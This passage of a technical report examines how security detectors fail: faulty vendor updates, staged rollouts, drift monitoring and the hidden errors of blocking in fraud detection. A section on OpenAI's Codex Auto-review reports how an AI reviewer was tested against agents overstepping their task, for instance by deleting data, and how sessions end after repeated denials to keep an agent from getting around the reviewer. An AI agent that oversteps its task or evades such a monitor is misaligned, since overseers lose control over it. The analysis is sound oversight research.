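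CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Releasing it first to ten ordinary computers would probably have revealed the fault, since the crash came the next time Windows reported the relevant kind of activity. If CrowdStrike had started with 0.1% of the machines the update eventually affected, about 8,500 would have crashed.

The update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so it illustrates a risk of shadow mode. A detector that only observes still has to run, and if it runs inside the core of the operating system, as part of CrowdStrike's sensor does, it can crash the machine without taking any action. Shadow mode on customers' computers therefore needs its own staged release.

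CrowdStrike has since added tests that put a specific value in every field and a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. New patterns now go to a canary group and then through successive rings, with a waiting period after each. The company says this should limit the damage from spikes in false positives as well as from crashes.

### Microsoft Defender and DigiCert, spring 2026

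Microsoft's error with two DigiCert certificates began with a real attack. DigiCert issues digital certificates, which let a computer check who runs a website or who made a program. Attackers sent malware disguised as a screenshot to a member of DigiCert's support staff, obtained valid certificates, and used some of them to sign malicious programs. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates.

Microsoft added detections for this malware to Defender. iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026) reported that after one update, Defender flagged two of DigiCert's root certificates as a severe threat and quarantined them. Neither root had been part of the attack. Windows trusts a root certificate directly and uses it to verify many others, so losing one can make genuine websites and programs fail verification.

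Microsoft blamed overly broad detection logic and said it had corrected the rule the same day, according to El Balad's *إنذار خاطئ من Microsoft Defender يسقط شهادات DigiCert الموثوقة من ويندوز*, an Arabic news report. The security researcher Florian Roth dated the fault to an update on Thursday 30 April, but administrators were still getting a flood of alerts that weekend, so "the same day" seems to mean the day Microsoft discovered the mistake. A later update restored the certificates, but some users had already reinstalled Windows because they believed the alert, according to Rambler's *Microsoft Defender принял легитимные сертификаты DigiCert за троян*.

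Microsoft explained the rule but not why testing missed the problem. The tests may have covered only clean program files, whereas Windows keeps these certificates in its registry, the database of its settings. Scanning a freshly installed computer might not have been enough either, because Windows may not fetch some root certificates until it first needs them. A computer that had been in normal use for a few weeks would have been a better test.

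### The Codex reviewer, July 2026

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs most of its commands inside a sandbox. When a command needs to run outside it, a second agent called Auto-review can approve or deny the request in place of the user. Before release, OpenAI tested Auto-review for both wrong denials and wrong approvals (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). It approved 99.1% of requests from OpenAI's own staff that users had approved, which implies a false-positive rate of about 0.9% if the users were right. It denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped its task, for instance by deleting data.

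Version 0.144.0 of the Codex command-line program became the stable release on 9 July 2026 (Tech Dev Notes, *Codex CLI 0.144.0*, 2026). Daniel Vaughan's *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* reports that this version gave the reviewer new instructions, and that the reviewer began to treat ordinary code pushes to private shared code stores as data theft. A push uploads a programmer's changes to a code store. Vaughan also reports that the reviewer flagged routine publishing of software packages and replacement of old credentials.

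In its release note for version 0.144.2 of 13 July, which Vaughan quotes, OpenAI said it had restored the previous review policy, request format and tool behaviour after "rolling back a prompting regression". The note confirms that the new instructions were faulty and that OpenAI withdrew them within four days. It doesn't mention pushes or data theft, so those claims depend on Vaughan's account. Most of the user complaints he lists don't strengthen the case, because they concern a different OpenAI classifier, which flags accounts for risky cyber activity.

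The reported mistake is still plausible. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature's documentation, lists sending private data to untrusted destinations among the actions the reviewer should block. A push sends private code to another computer, and whether that is theft depends on who controls the destination.

The detector was a language model, and the update changed its written instructions (the prompt). An engineer can't tell from reading a prompt how the model will treat every case, so even a small edit needs a full test. Running a few hundred ordinary pushes through each new version would very probably have caught a fault as broad as the one Vaughan describes, although he is right that no set of tests can guarantee that a new prompt is an improvement.

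An overall approval rate might not have revealed the problem. Suppose pushes make up 1% of requests and the new instructions cause the reviewer to deny them all. Approval falls from 99.1% to 98.1%, which still looks high even though the number of denials has more than doubled. Tracking the approval rate separately for each type of action would show the rate for pushes dropping from nearly 100% to zero. OpenAI's internal traffic may also have been a poor sample for catching the problem, since its staff push to OpenAI's own code repositories and customers use many others.

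### Protected lists, caps and automatic halts

A protected list can limit the harm from a bad update that has passed every test. It names files and settings that the system may flag but never remove without a person's approval. Svchost.exe and the Windows root certificates are obvious entries. The list has to identify a file by its fingerprint or a verified signature from its maker, because malware can easily use the name svchost.exe. It also has to be kept separate from the detection update, or a faulty update could overwrite it.

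A protected list that identifies files by their fingerprints goes out of date when Microsoft updates Windows, because the new files have different fingerprints. Identifying files by the maker's signature avoids that problem, but it also protects an infected program if attackers get it signed, as they did at 3CX. The list should therefore include only items whose removal would disable the computer. A protected list would not have prevented CrowdStrike's crash.

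A cap limits how many automatic actions the system takes in a given time. Suppose a company with 2,000 computers normally isolates two a day and sets a cap of 10 an hour. If a false alarm flags all 2,000, the system isolates 10, then stops and refers the rest to a person. But if a real worm infects 200 computers, the other 190 stay connected until that person raises the cap, so a cap only makes sense when someone is on duty.

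The vendor needs to count actions by verdict across all customers and hold back a verdict that suddenly accounts for thousands of them. A cap on each machine would not have stopped McAfee's error, which needed only one quarantine per computer. With a cap of 10 at each customer, 50,000 companies could still isolate 500,000 computers in the first hour. The age of the file helps to separate a mistake from an outbreak, because a worm's file is usually new, while a program that has been on millions of computers unchanged for a year is unlikely to have just become malware.

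An automatic halt stops an update from spreading further when certain measurements get worse. CISA recommends an automatic breaker or emergency stop for rollouts, with written limits on acceptable error rates. Choosing the limit is another threshold problem. Suppose a ring of 10,000 machines normally reports 20 quarantines an hour, and the vendor halts the release at 40. If quarantines occur independently, chance alone would trigger the halt in only about 1 hour in 19,000. A fault that quarantines one file on 1% of the machines adds 100 quarantines, which is well over the limit. A fault that affects 0.1% adds 10, bringing the total to about 30, which usually doesn't trigger the halt. Lowering the limit to 30 would catch about half of these smaller faults, but it would also stop a good update roughly every two days.

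The vendor has to count machines that stop reporting as well as quarantines, because a crashed computer reports nothing. CrowdStrike says the number of connected sensors typically varies by about 1% from week to week, so a crash affecting fewer machines than that would be hard to see in the total. Comparing the machines in one release stage with similar machines that haven't received the update makes such a crash easier to detect.

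OpenAI's Codex ends a session after repeated denials, partly to keep the agent from trying to get around the reviewer that issues them. If the reviewer is at fault, this stops legitimate work. If denials rise across many unrelated users at once, right after an update, that is a reason to halt the update rather than individual sessions.

### What a delay costs

Every hour of testing delays the new detection for customers. CrowdStrike said it designed this type of update to respond to new threats "at operational speed", and Microsoft was reacting to malware that carried valid signatures from a trusted company. CISA accepts that urgent security fixes may need to go out faster than routine content. It also warns customers that staying on older versions has its own risks, and it prefers that vendors improve their release process rather than slow it down.

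Suppose a vendor protects 2 million machines, and 1 update in 1,000 has a serious fault that costs $100 per machine. Releasing to everyone at once costs an average of $200,000 per update. A staged release that confines the fault to 1% of machines cuts this to $2,000 but delays protection by an average of four hours. If the new malware infects five customers an hour, at $5,000 each, the delay costs $100,000, so staging is the better choice. At 50 infections an hour, the delay costs $1 million, so the vendor should release immediately. The two options cost the same at about 10 infections an hour.

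The vendor can also shorten the stages. At 50 infections an hour, a half-hour delay costs $125,000, which makes staging worthwhile again if the fault can be found in that time. Half an hour is probably enough to find a crash like CrowdStrike's or a missing svchost.exe, so even an urgent update can usually go through a brief first stage. Rarer faults take longer to find. Updates that replace each other every few minutes, as Cloudflare's bot feature file did, leave time only for automatic checks.

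The need for speed was a weaker excuse in these cases than the vendors' general argument suggests. CrowdStrike's update was meant to gather data, so delaying it by a day would have reduced protection only slightly. Roth pointed out that the last certificate DigiCert revoked dated from 17 April, more than ten days before Defender's faulty update. Malware signed earlier could still have been circulating, but after more than ten days, a few more hours of testing seem unlikely to have added much risk.

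CrowdStrike now lets customers choose when and where they receive new detection patterns. A hospital can sensibly update its office computers before those on its wards. But if most customers wait for others to try an update first, the early group shrinks to a few customers and the vendor learns less from it.

Vendors can also release a detection separately from the action it triggers. After a short canary stage to catch crashes, they can send the new detection to everyone as an alert, then switch on automatic quarantine for one group of machines at a time. In the DigiCert error, this would have left the certificates in place on most machines, although frightened users might still have reinstalled Windows. However, an alert stops nothing until someone reads it, so for fast-moving malware the vendor may have to switch on quarantine within minutes.

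## Detecting drift after release

A detector that passes every release stage can still get worse afterwards, because the files, emails and visitors it classifies keep changing. The operator has to notice the change, work out its cause, and decide whether to retrain the detector, withhold some of its verdicts or leave it alone.

### What can change

| What changes | Example | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
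| Threats | Malware authors start compressing their programs with a new tool | The detector misses more malware |
| Harmless items | A popular backup program starts encrypting its files, as ransomware does | The detector quarantines the backup program |
| Base rate | Police shut down a phishing gang, and phishing falls from 2% of mail to 0.5% | A larger share of the held emails is harmless |
| Data feed | A new mail gateway removes a header that the detector relies on | Misses or false alarms, depending on how the detector treats a missing value |

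In the base-rate example, the detector still catches 90% of phishing and flags 1% of harmless mail, but its precision falls from 65% to 31%. Raising the threshold would help, while adding new examples of phishing would do little.

A broken data feed needs repair at its source. Retraining on the damaged data could make the detector depend on the fault, and it might fail again once somebody fixes the feed. Agent detectors have a similar problem with tools that were missing from their training data.

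Statisticians classify these changes differently. Let x stand for an item's features and y for whether it is a threat. Covariate shift is a change in P(x), how often particular features occur. Prior probability shift is a change in P(y), the base rate of threats. Concept drift, in the strict sense, is a change in P(y|x), the chance that an item with given features is a threat. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues note in *Transcending TRANSCEND* (2020) that security researchers usually call all three concept drift, because it is very hard to tell how much of the error comes from each.

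Strict concept drift is the hardest to notice. Suppose scammers start using the same remote-support program as a company's own IT staff. The file is identical, so the detector gives it the same score as last year, even though the program is now more likely to be part of a scam. Unless the program also becomes more common, comparing features or scores can't reveal the change, so the operator needs labels to detect it.

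### Why accuracy is hard to watch

Measuring a detector's error rates every week can reveal drift, but it requires true labels, which arrive late in security. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) cites a finding that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle, and a detector can fail completely in that time.

Experts can label files sooner, but an average company can label only about 80 a day, according to an estimate that Pendlebury and colleagues also cite. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares this with an estimate of up to 10,000 new apps a day at Google's app store.

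A random sample of 80 files a day works reasonably well for estimating the detection rate if a tenth of them are malicious. If only 1 in 1,000 is, the sample includes a malicious file about every 12 days, and collecting 100 would take more than three years. Blocking an item also often hides its true label, since nobody learns what it would have done.

Most drift monitors therefore track the items' features and the detector's scores, which are available immediately. These can change without causing any errors, and errors can increase without much change in either.

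### Comparing scores and counting actions

The population stability index, or PSI, compares the detector's current scores with those from a reference period. The operator divides the range of scores into bins and finds the share of items in each bin for both periods. The index is the sum, over all bins, of

(current share − reference share) × ln(current share / reference share)

It is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they move apart. By custom, operators treat a value below 0.1 as stable.

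| Score bin | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 85% | 0.003 |
| Middle | 8% | 10% | 0.004 |
| High, where the system acts | 2% | 5% | 0.027 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.035 |

The total is about 0.035 (the rows don't sum exactly because of rounding), well under the alarm threshold. But the top bin's share of items has grown to 2.5 times its original size, so a service that checks 100,000 items a day now takes 5,000 automatic actions instead of 2,000. If the other two bins kept their relative sizes, the top bin would have to reach about 8.6% of items, more than four times its original share, before the index passed 0.1.

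The index can also stay low when the detection rate falls. Suppose 1% of items are threats, and a detector catches 90% of them and flags 0.1% of harmless items, so it acts on about 1% of all items. If its detection rate drops to 60%, misses quadruple and the action rate falls to 0.7%. With one bin for items it acts on and another for the rest, the index is 0.001.

The action rate needs its own alarm, with a lower and an upper limit. At 10,000 items a day and a normal rate of 2%, chance alone would usually keep the number of actions between about 170 and 230, so 500 would stand out. Real counts vary more because phishing and malware arrive in campaigns, so the operator should set the limits from the variation in past weeks. An alarm doesn't show whether the extra actions are wrong. A rise to 500 could come from a genuine attack, so somebody has to check a sample of the flagged items.

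The choice of reference period also affects how soon the index detects gradual drift. Suppose the top bin's share grows by a fifth every month for a year, from 2% to nearly 18%. If the operator compares each month with the one before, the index never exceeds 0.007. With a fixed reference from before the growth began, it passes 0.1 in the eighth month. An alarm set at 50% above the original action rate would sound in the third month.

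### Comparing the items themselves

The index uses one number per item. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares many features at once. The software first calculates how similar each pair of items is, on a scale from nearly 0 for very different items to 1 for identical ones. It then averages the similarities within the reference batch, within the new batch and between the two:

MMD² = average within reference + average within new − 2 × average between

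If both batches come from the same source, an item resembles the other batch about as much as its own, and the result is close to zero. If average similarity is 0.60 within one batch, 0.58 within the other and 0.50 between them, the result is 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. To judge whether 0.18 is large, the software shuffles the items between the two batches many times and repeats the calculation. If only 1% of the shuffles give 0.18 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation. An operator who ran this test weekly and accepted a 5% chance of a false alarm each time could expect two or three false alarms a year.

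A one-class model learns a boundary around a single batch of items, without labels. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* proposes dividing the number of items outside the boundary by the number inside. If 5 of the first 50 files are outside, the ratio is 5/45, or 0.11. If 15 of the next 50 are outside, it rises to 15/35, or 0.43. A change larger than a preset limit triggers an alarm, and the software draws a new boundary around the latest batch. The method took much less computing time than MMD, partly because the boundary stays the same until there is an alarm.

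Both methods can react to changes that don't matter, such as when a new version of Windows alters thousands of files without affecting the detector's verdicts. Both methods can also miss a small but important change, because a new kind of malware that makes up 1 in 10,000 files barely affects the average of a batch.

### Withholding doubtful verdicts

Conformal methods assess one item at a time and withhold the verdict if the item fits its assigned class poorly. Barbero and colleagues' simplest version works like this:

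1. Before release, set aside some labelled files that the detector has not trained on. These are the calibration set.
2. Give each one a nonconformity score, which measures how badly it fits its class. For a detector that separates harmless files from malware with a boundary, files close to the boundary fit badly.
3. When the detector classifies a new file as harmless, find the share of harmless calibration files that fit at least as badly. This share is the p-value. Use the malicious calibration files in the same way if the verdict is "malicious".
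4. Withhold the verdict if the p-value is below a limit, which can differ between the two classes.

Suppose the detector classifies a file as harmless, but only 20 of 1,000 harmless calibration files fit that class as badly as this one does. The p-value is 0.02, which is below a limit of 0.05, so the system withholds the verdict and sends the file for another check. Barbero and colleagues chose the pair of limits that gave the best results on the remaining verdicts while withholding fewer than 15%.

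The system still has to do something with the file in the meantime. For suspected fake accounts, Barbero and colleagues suggest requiring a puzzle at the next login if the verdict is doubtful and proof of identity if it isn't. The puzzle is a good use of a reversible action because a wrongly suspected owner can easily solve it.

Conformal prediction, the theory behind the method, can guarantee an error rate if new items come from the same source as the calibration set. Drift breaks that assumption, so the p-value is still a useful warning but no longer carries a guarantee. New malware can also land far on the harmless side of the boundary, where it gets a high p-value and passes.

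### How quickly malware detectors decay

Researchers often tested malware detectors by mixing files from several years and splitting them at random into training and test sets. A detector could then be trained on a program from 2016 and tested on one from 2015. Pendlebury and colleagues measured how much this inflated the results, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malware.

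They scored each detector by F1, which combines precision and the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

Drebin, a malware detector that uses features such as an app's permissions and web addresses, had an F1 score of 0.91 when apps from different years were randomly mixed across the training and test data. When it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, its average F1 was 0.58. In the same comparison, MaMaDroid, which models how an app's functions call each other, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. Over the two years, Drebin missed 3,851 malicious apps, about half of the malware in the test, and raised 965 false alarms.

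Barbero and colleagues extended the test to 2018, with 259,235 apps. When no verdicts were withheld, Drebin became worse than random guessing in under a year. The best conformal method, which takes a majority vote among ten versions of the detector, raised the average F1 over four years from 0.48 to 0.95 on the verdicts it didn't withhold. The simple version described above raised it from 0.44 to 0.76. Withholding verdicts according to the detector's own probabilities gave an F1 of only 0.53, even with ten versions.

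The conformal methods withheld about 26 verdicts a day on average. A company that can label 80 a day could check that many, but the count depends on the size of the research sample. An app store that received 10,000 apps a day and withheld 15% of its verdicts would have 1,500 to check.

Barbero and colleagues also overstate one result. For two of their three methods, F1 among the withheld apps was zero, and they conclude that all the withheld verdicts would have been wrong. But F1 ignores harmless apps that the detector correctly passes. A score of zero shows only that the detector would have missed all the withheld malware, and some of its verdicts on the withheld harmless apps may have been correct.

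Windows detectors may decay more slowly. *Trident* tested a decision-tree model on BODMAS, a collection of dated Windows files, training it on files from September 2019 and earlier and following it for a year. Its F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91, entirely because it missed more malware. In each of the first nine months, it missed less than 5% of the malware from families (groups of related programs) in its training data, but it missed 11%, 14% and 15% in the last three. An operator who checked it after six months would have seen little sign of a problem.

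New families grew over the year from 3% of the malware in the first test month to 15% in the last. They explain only part of the decline. About three quarters of the misses in the last month came from families the model had trained on, which suggests that their makers had changed them.

A newer and much larger collection, EMBER2024, covers Windows files from September 2023 to December 2024, at 45,000 files a week. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* reports that the dataset's creators observed their baseline detectors resisting several weeks of drift. However, the standard test period is only 12 weeks, which would have missed most of the decline in BODMAS.

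### Whether drift alarms predict errors

A drift alarm is useful only if accuracy tends to fall afterwards. Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, tested this on the six largest malware families in EMBER2024. They trained a new decision tree every two months, measured how much its rules had changed, and checked whether this correlated with the next change in accuracy.

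For trees that separated one family from harmless files, the average correlations were only about 0.2, and the correlations varied widely between families. One measure had a correlation of 0.8 for the wacatac family and −0.85 for cosmu, so the same reading would be a good sign for one family and a bad sign for the other.

The results were better when each tree separated two malware families. The best measure then had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.23 for the share of verdicts withheld by Barbero and colleagues' simple conformal method. Their ten-version method, which was the best on Android apps, had a correlation of about zero.

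The data covered only about seven two-month periods, so chance could easily have produced some of the strongest correlations in either direction. Kalný and colleagues suggest combining several signals, because different signals worked for different families. That seems sensible, but it also increases false alarms.

It is also unclear how early the alarms would sound. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization* sets out a plan to compare them with an alarm based on measured performance, with each set to the same false-alarm rate, but its November 2026 version has no results.

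### Retraining on a schedule, after an alarm, or not at all

Pendlebury and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of how much human work different policies require. They ran the two Android detectors for two years under each policy and counted how many apps a person would have to label or check. For partial retraining, they chose the apps with the most uncertain verdicts.

| Policy | Apps to label | Verdicts withheld | Average F1, Drebin | Average F1, MaMaDroid |
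|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Withhold doubtful verdicts | 0 | 10,283 for Drebin, 3,595 for MaMaDroid | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Retrain monthly on 1% of new apps | 709 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Retrain monthly on 5% | 3,589 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Retrain monthly on all new apps | 71,988 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

At 80 apps a day, labelling 1% of the apps would take one company about 9 working days over the two-year test. Checking all of Drebin's withheld verdicts would take 129 days and give nearly the same F1. Labelling every app would take 900 days, longer than the test lasted.

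Withholding verdicts also made MaMaDroid slightly worse. The withholding method was an older one based on the detector's own probabilities, so this result doesn't count against conformal methods, but it shows that those probabilities can misidentify which verdicts are doubtful. The F1 score for withholding leaves out the withheld apps, and somebody still has to decide what to do with them.

McFadden and colleagues tested combinations of the two policies on newer Android apps, from 2021 to 2023, with their own detector, which used Drebin's features and was trained on the first year. Without updates, its average F1 was 0.61. Updating it with 50 labels a month raised this to 0.72, and 400 labels a month raised it only to 0.77. Withholding 400 verdicts a month without retraining gave 0.75, and combining 400 labels with 400 withheld verdicts gave 0.86.

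On the apps from 2014 to 2018, 50 labels a month raised F1 from 0.58 to 0.71, while withholding 400 verdicts raised it only to 0.63. McFadden and colleagues ran each combination once, so small differences may be due to chance. In both sets of apps, though, the first 50 labels brought most of the benefit of retraining.

The choice of features mattered even more. On the newer apps, the same detector with a smaller feature set reached only 0.58, even with 400 labels and 400 withheld verdicts a month. It did better with Drebin's features and no maintenance.

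Retraining only after a drift alarm could take less work than retraining on a fixed schedule. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining* compares the two on 23,190 samples from five Android malware families, in batches of 50. A neural network trained only once misclassified 17.5% of the test samples. Retraining on every batch cut this to 3.3%. Retraining only when the one-class model raised an alarm gave an error rate of 5.1%, with about 65% fewer retrainings. The paper correctly describes this as a loss of less than 2% in accuracy, but it is also about 50% more errors than retraining on every batch.

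These figures are probably too optimistic for a real product. The models separated malware families from one another but were never used to classify harmless apps, and the researchers tuned them on the test data because they had so few samples. They also didn't try retraining on every third batch, which would have taken about as much work as retraining after alarms. So the experiment shows that occasional retraining works well, but not that the alarms came at good times to retrain.

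A small amount of labelling every month, with more after an alarm, therefore looks like the safest default. In *Trident*, retraining every month on 1% of the new Windows files, or about 66 a month, cut the decision-tree model's average miss rate from 6.4% to 4.2% without raising its false-positive rate. Regular retraining doesn't always keep accuracy high, though. Kalný and colleagues retrained every two months, and accuracy on wacatac still dropped to 60% mid-year. *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of Pendlebury and colleagues' work, also warns that retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

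Updating a detector with its own verdicts avoids the need for human labels, but it can also reinforce the detector's errors. DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that Barbero and colleagues tested, updates itself this way. Its performance was mediocre but fairly steady for 20 months, then deteriorated in the last four as training on its own wrong verdicts led it to make more of them.

Better features can reduce the need for retraining. The full Trident system combines the decision tree with rules about how programs behave when they run. A language model wrote these rules from reports on known malware. Without any new labels, the system missed 3.6% of the malware on average and had an F1 of 0.975 at both the start and the end of the year. It must first run each file in a sandbox, which can take five minutes or more, so it would be better suited to checking doubtful files than every download.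 The language model may also have seen some of the test malware during training. The rules alone did about as well on malware from 2026, after the model's training data ended, but the researchers used a single test set and did not track the rules' performance over time.

### Drift in harmless software and in deployed products

Most of this evidence concerns changes in malware. There is little evidence about changes in harmless software, which matter just as much for automatic actions because they cause false alarms.

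The limited evidence suggests that changes in harmless apps do less damage to a detector than changes in malware. In Barbero and colleagues' experiment, the share of harmless apps on which the detector withheld a verdict stayed fairly stable over four years, while the share for malware rose as the detector got worse. Kalný and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chow and colleagues, which found that harmless apps contributed very little to drift. That study used the same collection of apps as Barbero and colleagues' experiment, so the two results aren't independent. McFadden and colleagues say that harmless apps drift as developers add features, but they don't measure the effect separately.

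F1 is also a poor measure of this problem. Suppose a tenth of all files are malicious and a detector catches 90% of them. If its false-positive rate rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, F1 falls only from 0.947 to 0.943, while the number of harmless files in quarantine increases tenfold. The choice of test files can also hide false alarms. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as harmless only if no antivirus engine flagged it, and left out apps that one to three engines flagged. That made their labels more reliable, but it probably also removed many of the harmless apps most likely to cause false alarms.

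When Hakim and colleagues ran phishing detectors on a recent collection of mail, using thresholds they had set on older mail, the detectors raised far too many false alarms. The recent mail also came from a different source, so the passage of time was probably not the only cause.

There is even less public evidence from deployed products. All of these experiments replayed stored files, and none followed a commercial detector with its real customers, updates and automatic actions. A vendor could get such evidence with fairly little work by running last year's version in shadow mode next to the current one. Experts would need to label only a sample of the items on which the two versions disagree. This would show how many new threats the old version misses and how many new programs it wrongly flags, but not the mistakes that both versions share.

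## Measuring errors that blocking hides

When a detector blocks a payment, nobody finds out whether the payment was fraudulent. If it had gone through, the cardholder might have disputed it some weeks later, but a blocked payment leads to no dispute, whether or not it was fraudulent. Blocked emails and logins are similar. Unless somebody complains, the company can't tell a wrong block from a right one, and if it counts every block as a threat stopped, it records its mistakes as successes.

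### Selective labels

This is the selective-labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone gets to see. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, traces the term to *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) and explains it with the example of a small-loans company that wanted to compare software with its loan officers. When an officer had granted a loan that the software would have refused, the company could check the repayment record to see who was right, but it had no record for loans that the officers had refused and the software would have granted.

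A fraud team has the same trouble with its threshold. It knows how the allowed payments turned out, so it can work out what a stricter threshold would have done, but not what a looser one would have done. The team could bound the number of wrong blocks by assuming first that every blocked payment was fraudulent and then that none was, but with 200,000 blocks a day, the bounds would be 0 and 200,000.

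The missing outcomes also tend to push detectors towards blocking more, because missed fraud leads to a dispute while a wrong block produces no feedback. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026), a paper from an internship at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, tested a detector that revises its rules every week in response to its errors. Because the detector couldn't observe wrong blocks, it used allowed payments that scored one level below the threshold as a stand-in. With one of the language models tested, the revisions raised the share of fraud value caught by 19.3 percentage points but precision by only 5.4. Tan and colleagues consider the larger gain consistent with this imbalance in the feedback.

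Without true outcomes, an operator also can't see precision fall as threats get rarer. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) studied a program that looked for economic announcements by scanning share-index futures for sudden price moves. They checked its detections against the official calendar, without which nobody could have told the false ones from the real ones. Its precision averaged 95.5% on two sets of dates when announcements were common, but only 18.3% on a third set when they were rare.

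### Training on the detector's own verdicts

Suppose a detector wrongly blocks travellers who pay over hotel networks, and the team adds all blocked payments to its training data as fraud. The next model learns to associate hotel networks with fraud and blocks more travellers. It also does well in validation, because the validation data contain the same wrong labels.

Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, measured this effect on more than 500,000 applications to open accounts at a large bank. They replayed the applications through four rounds of training, a month apart, and labeled as fraud every application that earlier models had blocked. In each round they set the threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate based on those labels. The true rate roughly tripled between the first round and the last, but an operator would still have believed it was 5%.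 Dropping the oldest training data seemed to narrow the gap.

Leaving blocked payments out of the training data also causes a problem when a model is retrained. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk by Manapat about fraud detection at the payment company Stripe, describes a model that performed much worse when the team retrained it in the same way a year later. Manapat doubts that fraudsters' new tactics could explain such a large drop. The old model had blocked much of the fraud, which kept it out of the new model's training data. Manapat wrote in the abstract of an earlier version of the talk that a model trained on the remaining data is biased towards the kinds of fraud its predecessor missed.

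Blocked payments can outnumber those with known outcomes. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from eBay, describes a fraud detector trained on 2.06 million approved payments with known outcomes and 3.91 million blocked payments without them. Qu and colleagues used a newer model's risk scores in place of the missing outcomes. This raised the detector's precision on later payments by 4.7 percentage points when it had to catch 80% of fraud by value. But the test relied on chargebacks (payments that the bank reverses after a dispute), and a blocked payment can't have one. So the test can't show whether the newer model was right about the blocked payments. If the newer model shared the old model's mistakes, the training would have reinforced them.

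Malware detectors' mistakes are easier to check because a quarantined file still exists and an expert can examine it, but the detectors can still go wrong if nobody does. Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, traced the decline of DroidEvolver, a self-updating Android detector, to flaws in how it produced and used its own labels. They built a sturdier version, but Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025), in *ADAPT*, report that it also got worse quickly when it had only its own labels. The ADAPT method accepts a model's label only if the model's confidence is above a threshold, and it sets separate thresholds for malware and harmless files because malware changes more. It did better than rival methods on five collections of files, though a confidence threshold can't catch mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

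### The random holdout

The most direct way to find wrong blocks is to let some flagged items through. In a random holdout, the operator leaves a small random share unblocked and monitors what happens. Adyen's *Control traffic*, a help page from another payment company, calls this standard industry practice. *Software and methods for risk and fraud mitigation*, a patent by Bayer, Brocoum and Li (2014) now assigned to Visa, describes measuring how well active fraud rules work by processing randomly chosen payments without them.

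Suppose a platform blocks 200,000 payments a day. It releases a random 1% of them, or 2,000, and 300 prove legitimate. That suggests that 15% of all blocks are wrong, or about 30,000 a day. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 2,000) × 200,000 ≈ 3,100

so the true number is probably between 26,900 and 33,100.

The holdout also helps calculate the other error measures. If 10 million of the day's payments are legitimate, the false-positive rate is 30,000 out of 10 million, or 0.3%. If disputes later show that 30,000 fraudulent payments got past the detector, it caught about 170,000 of 200,000, a detection rate of 85%.

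In retraining, each released payment should count 100 times, because it represents 100 blocked ones. The released payments give the new model real outcomes for the kind of payment that the old one blocked. The platform can also use them to estimate the effect of a higher threshold before trying one.

The other 1,700 released payments were fraudulent and, at an average loss of $80 each, cost $136,000 a day. Releasing 200 payments a day for ten days would give the same margin of error for the ten-day average at a tenth of the daily cost. But the margin for any single day would be about 9,900 payments, so a fault that began yesterday could easily go unnoticed.

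Manapat explains that the seller usually loses the money after a dispute. A platform that knowingly lets fraud through to measure its own detector should therefore compensate the seller.

### Choosing what to release

Manapat recommends releasing more of the payments that score just above the threshold, where the detector is least sure, and very few of those with the highest scores. Each released payment then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of release, so one with a 1 in 20 chance counts as 20 payments.

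This saves money but can make the estimate less precise. Suppose 50,000 of the 200,000 blocks are close to the threshold and 40% of them are wrong, while about 7% of the rest are wrong, so the total is again about 30,000 wrong blocks. If the platform takes 1,500 of its 2,000 releases from the group near the threshold, it lets through about 1,370 fraudulent payments instead of 1,700, but the margin of error grows to about 3,500. The effect can be more extreme. If a payment with the top score had a 1 in 10,000 chance of release, and it was released and proved legitimate, it alone would add 10,000 wrong blocks to the estimate. Manapat's first estimates, over a rolling 90-day window, jumped about because payments with very large weights entered and left the window.

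Fraudsters often retry a blocked card. If the platform decides at random whether to release each attempt, someone who tries 100 times, with a 1% chance of release each time, has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Repeated attempts by the same person also aren't independent evidence. If the 2,000 released payments came from 400 people trying five times each, the margin would be about 7,000, not 3,100. Manapat's solution is to release or block each payment session as a whole. Making one random choice per card would also stop a fraudster from getting another chance by starting a new session.

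Adyen leaves some payments out of its holdout, including those of €2,000 or more, those it has refused several times in a row and those from high-risk countries. These exclusions limit losses but leave errors in those groups unmeasured. If 40,000 of the 200,000 blocks fell into such groups and 15% of the other 160,000 were wrong, the total number of wrong blocks could be anywhere from 24,000 to 64,000. Legitimate customers in high-risk countries may well be among those most likely to be wrongly blocked.

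### When release is too dangerous

Release makes sense when the operator can cap the harm and pay for it, and when the outcome will become known. A small card payment usually meets both conditions. Suspected ransomware doesn't, because one release could cost a company its network. Other methods are safer, though each can give a wrong answer:

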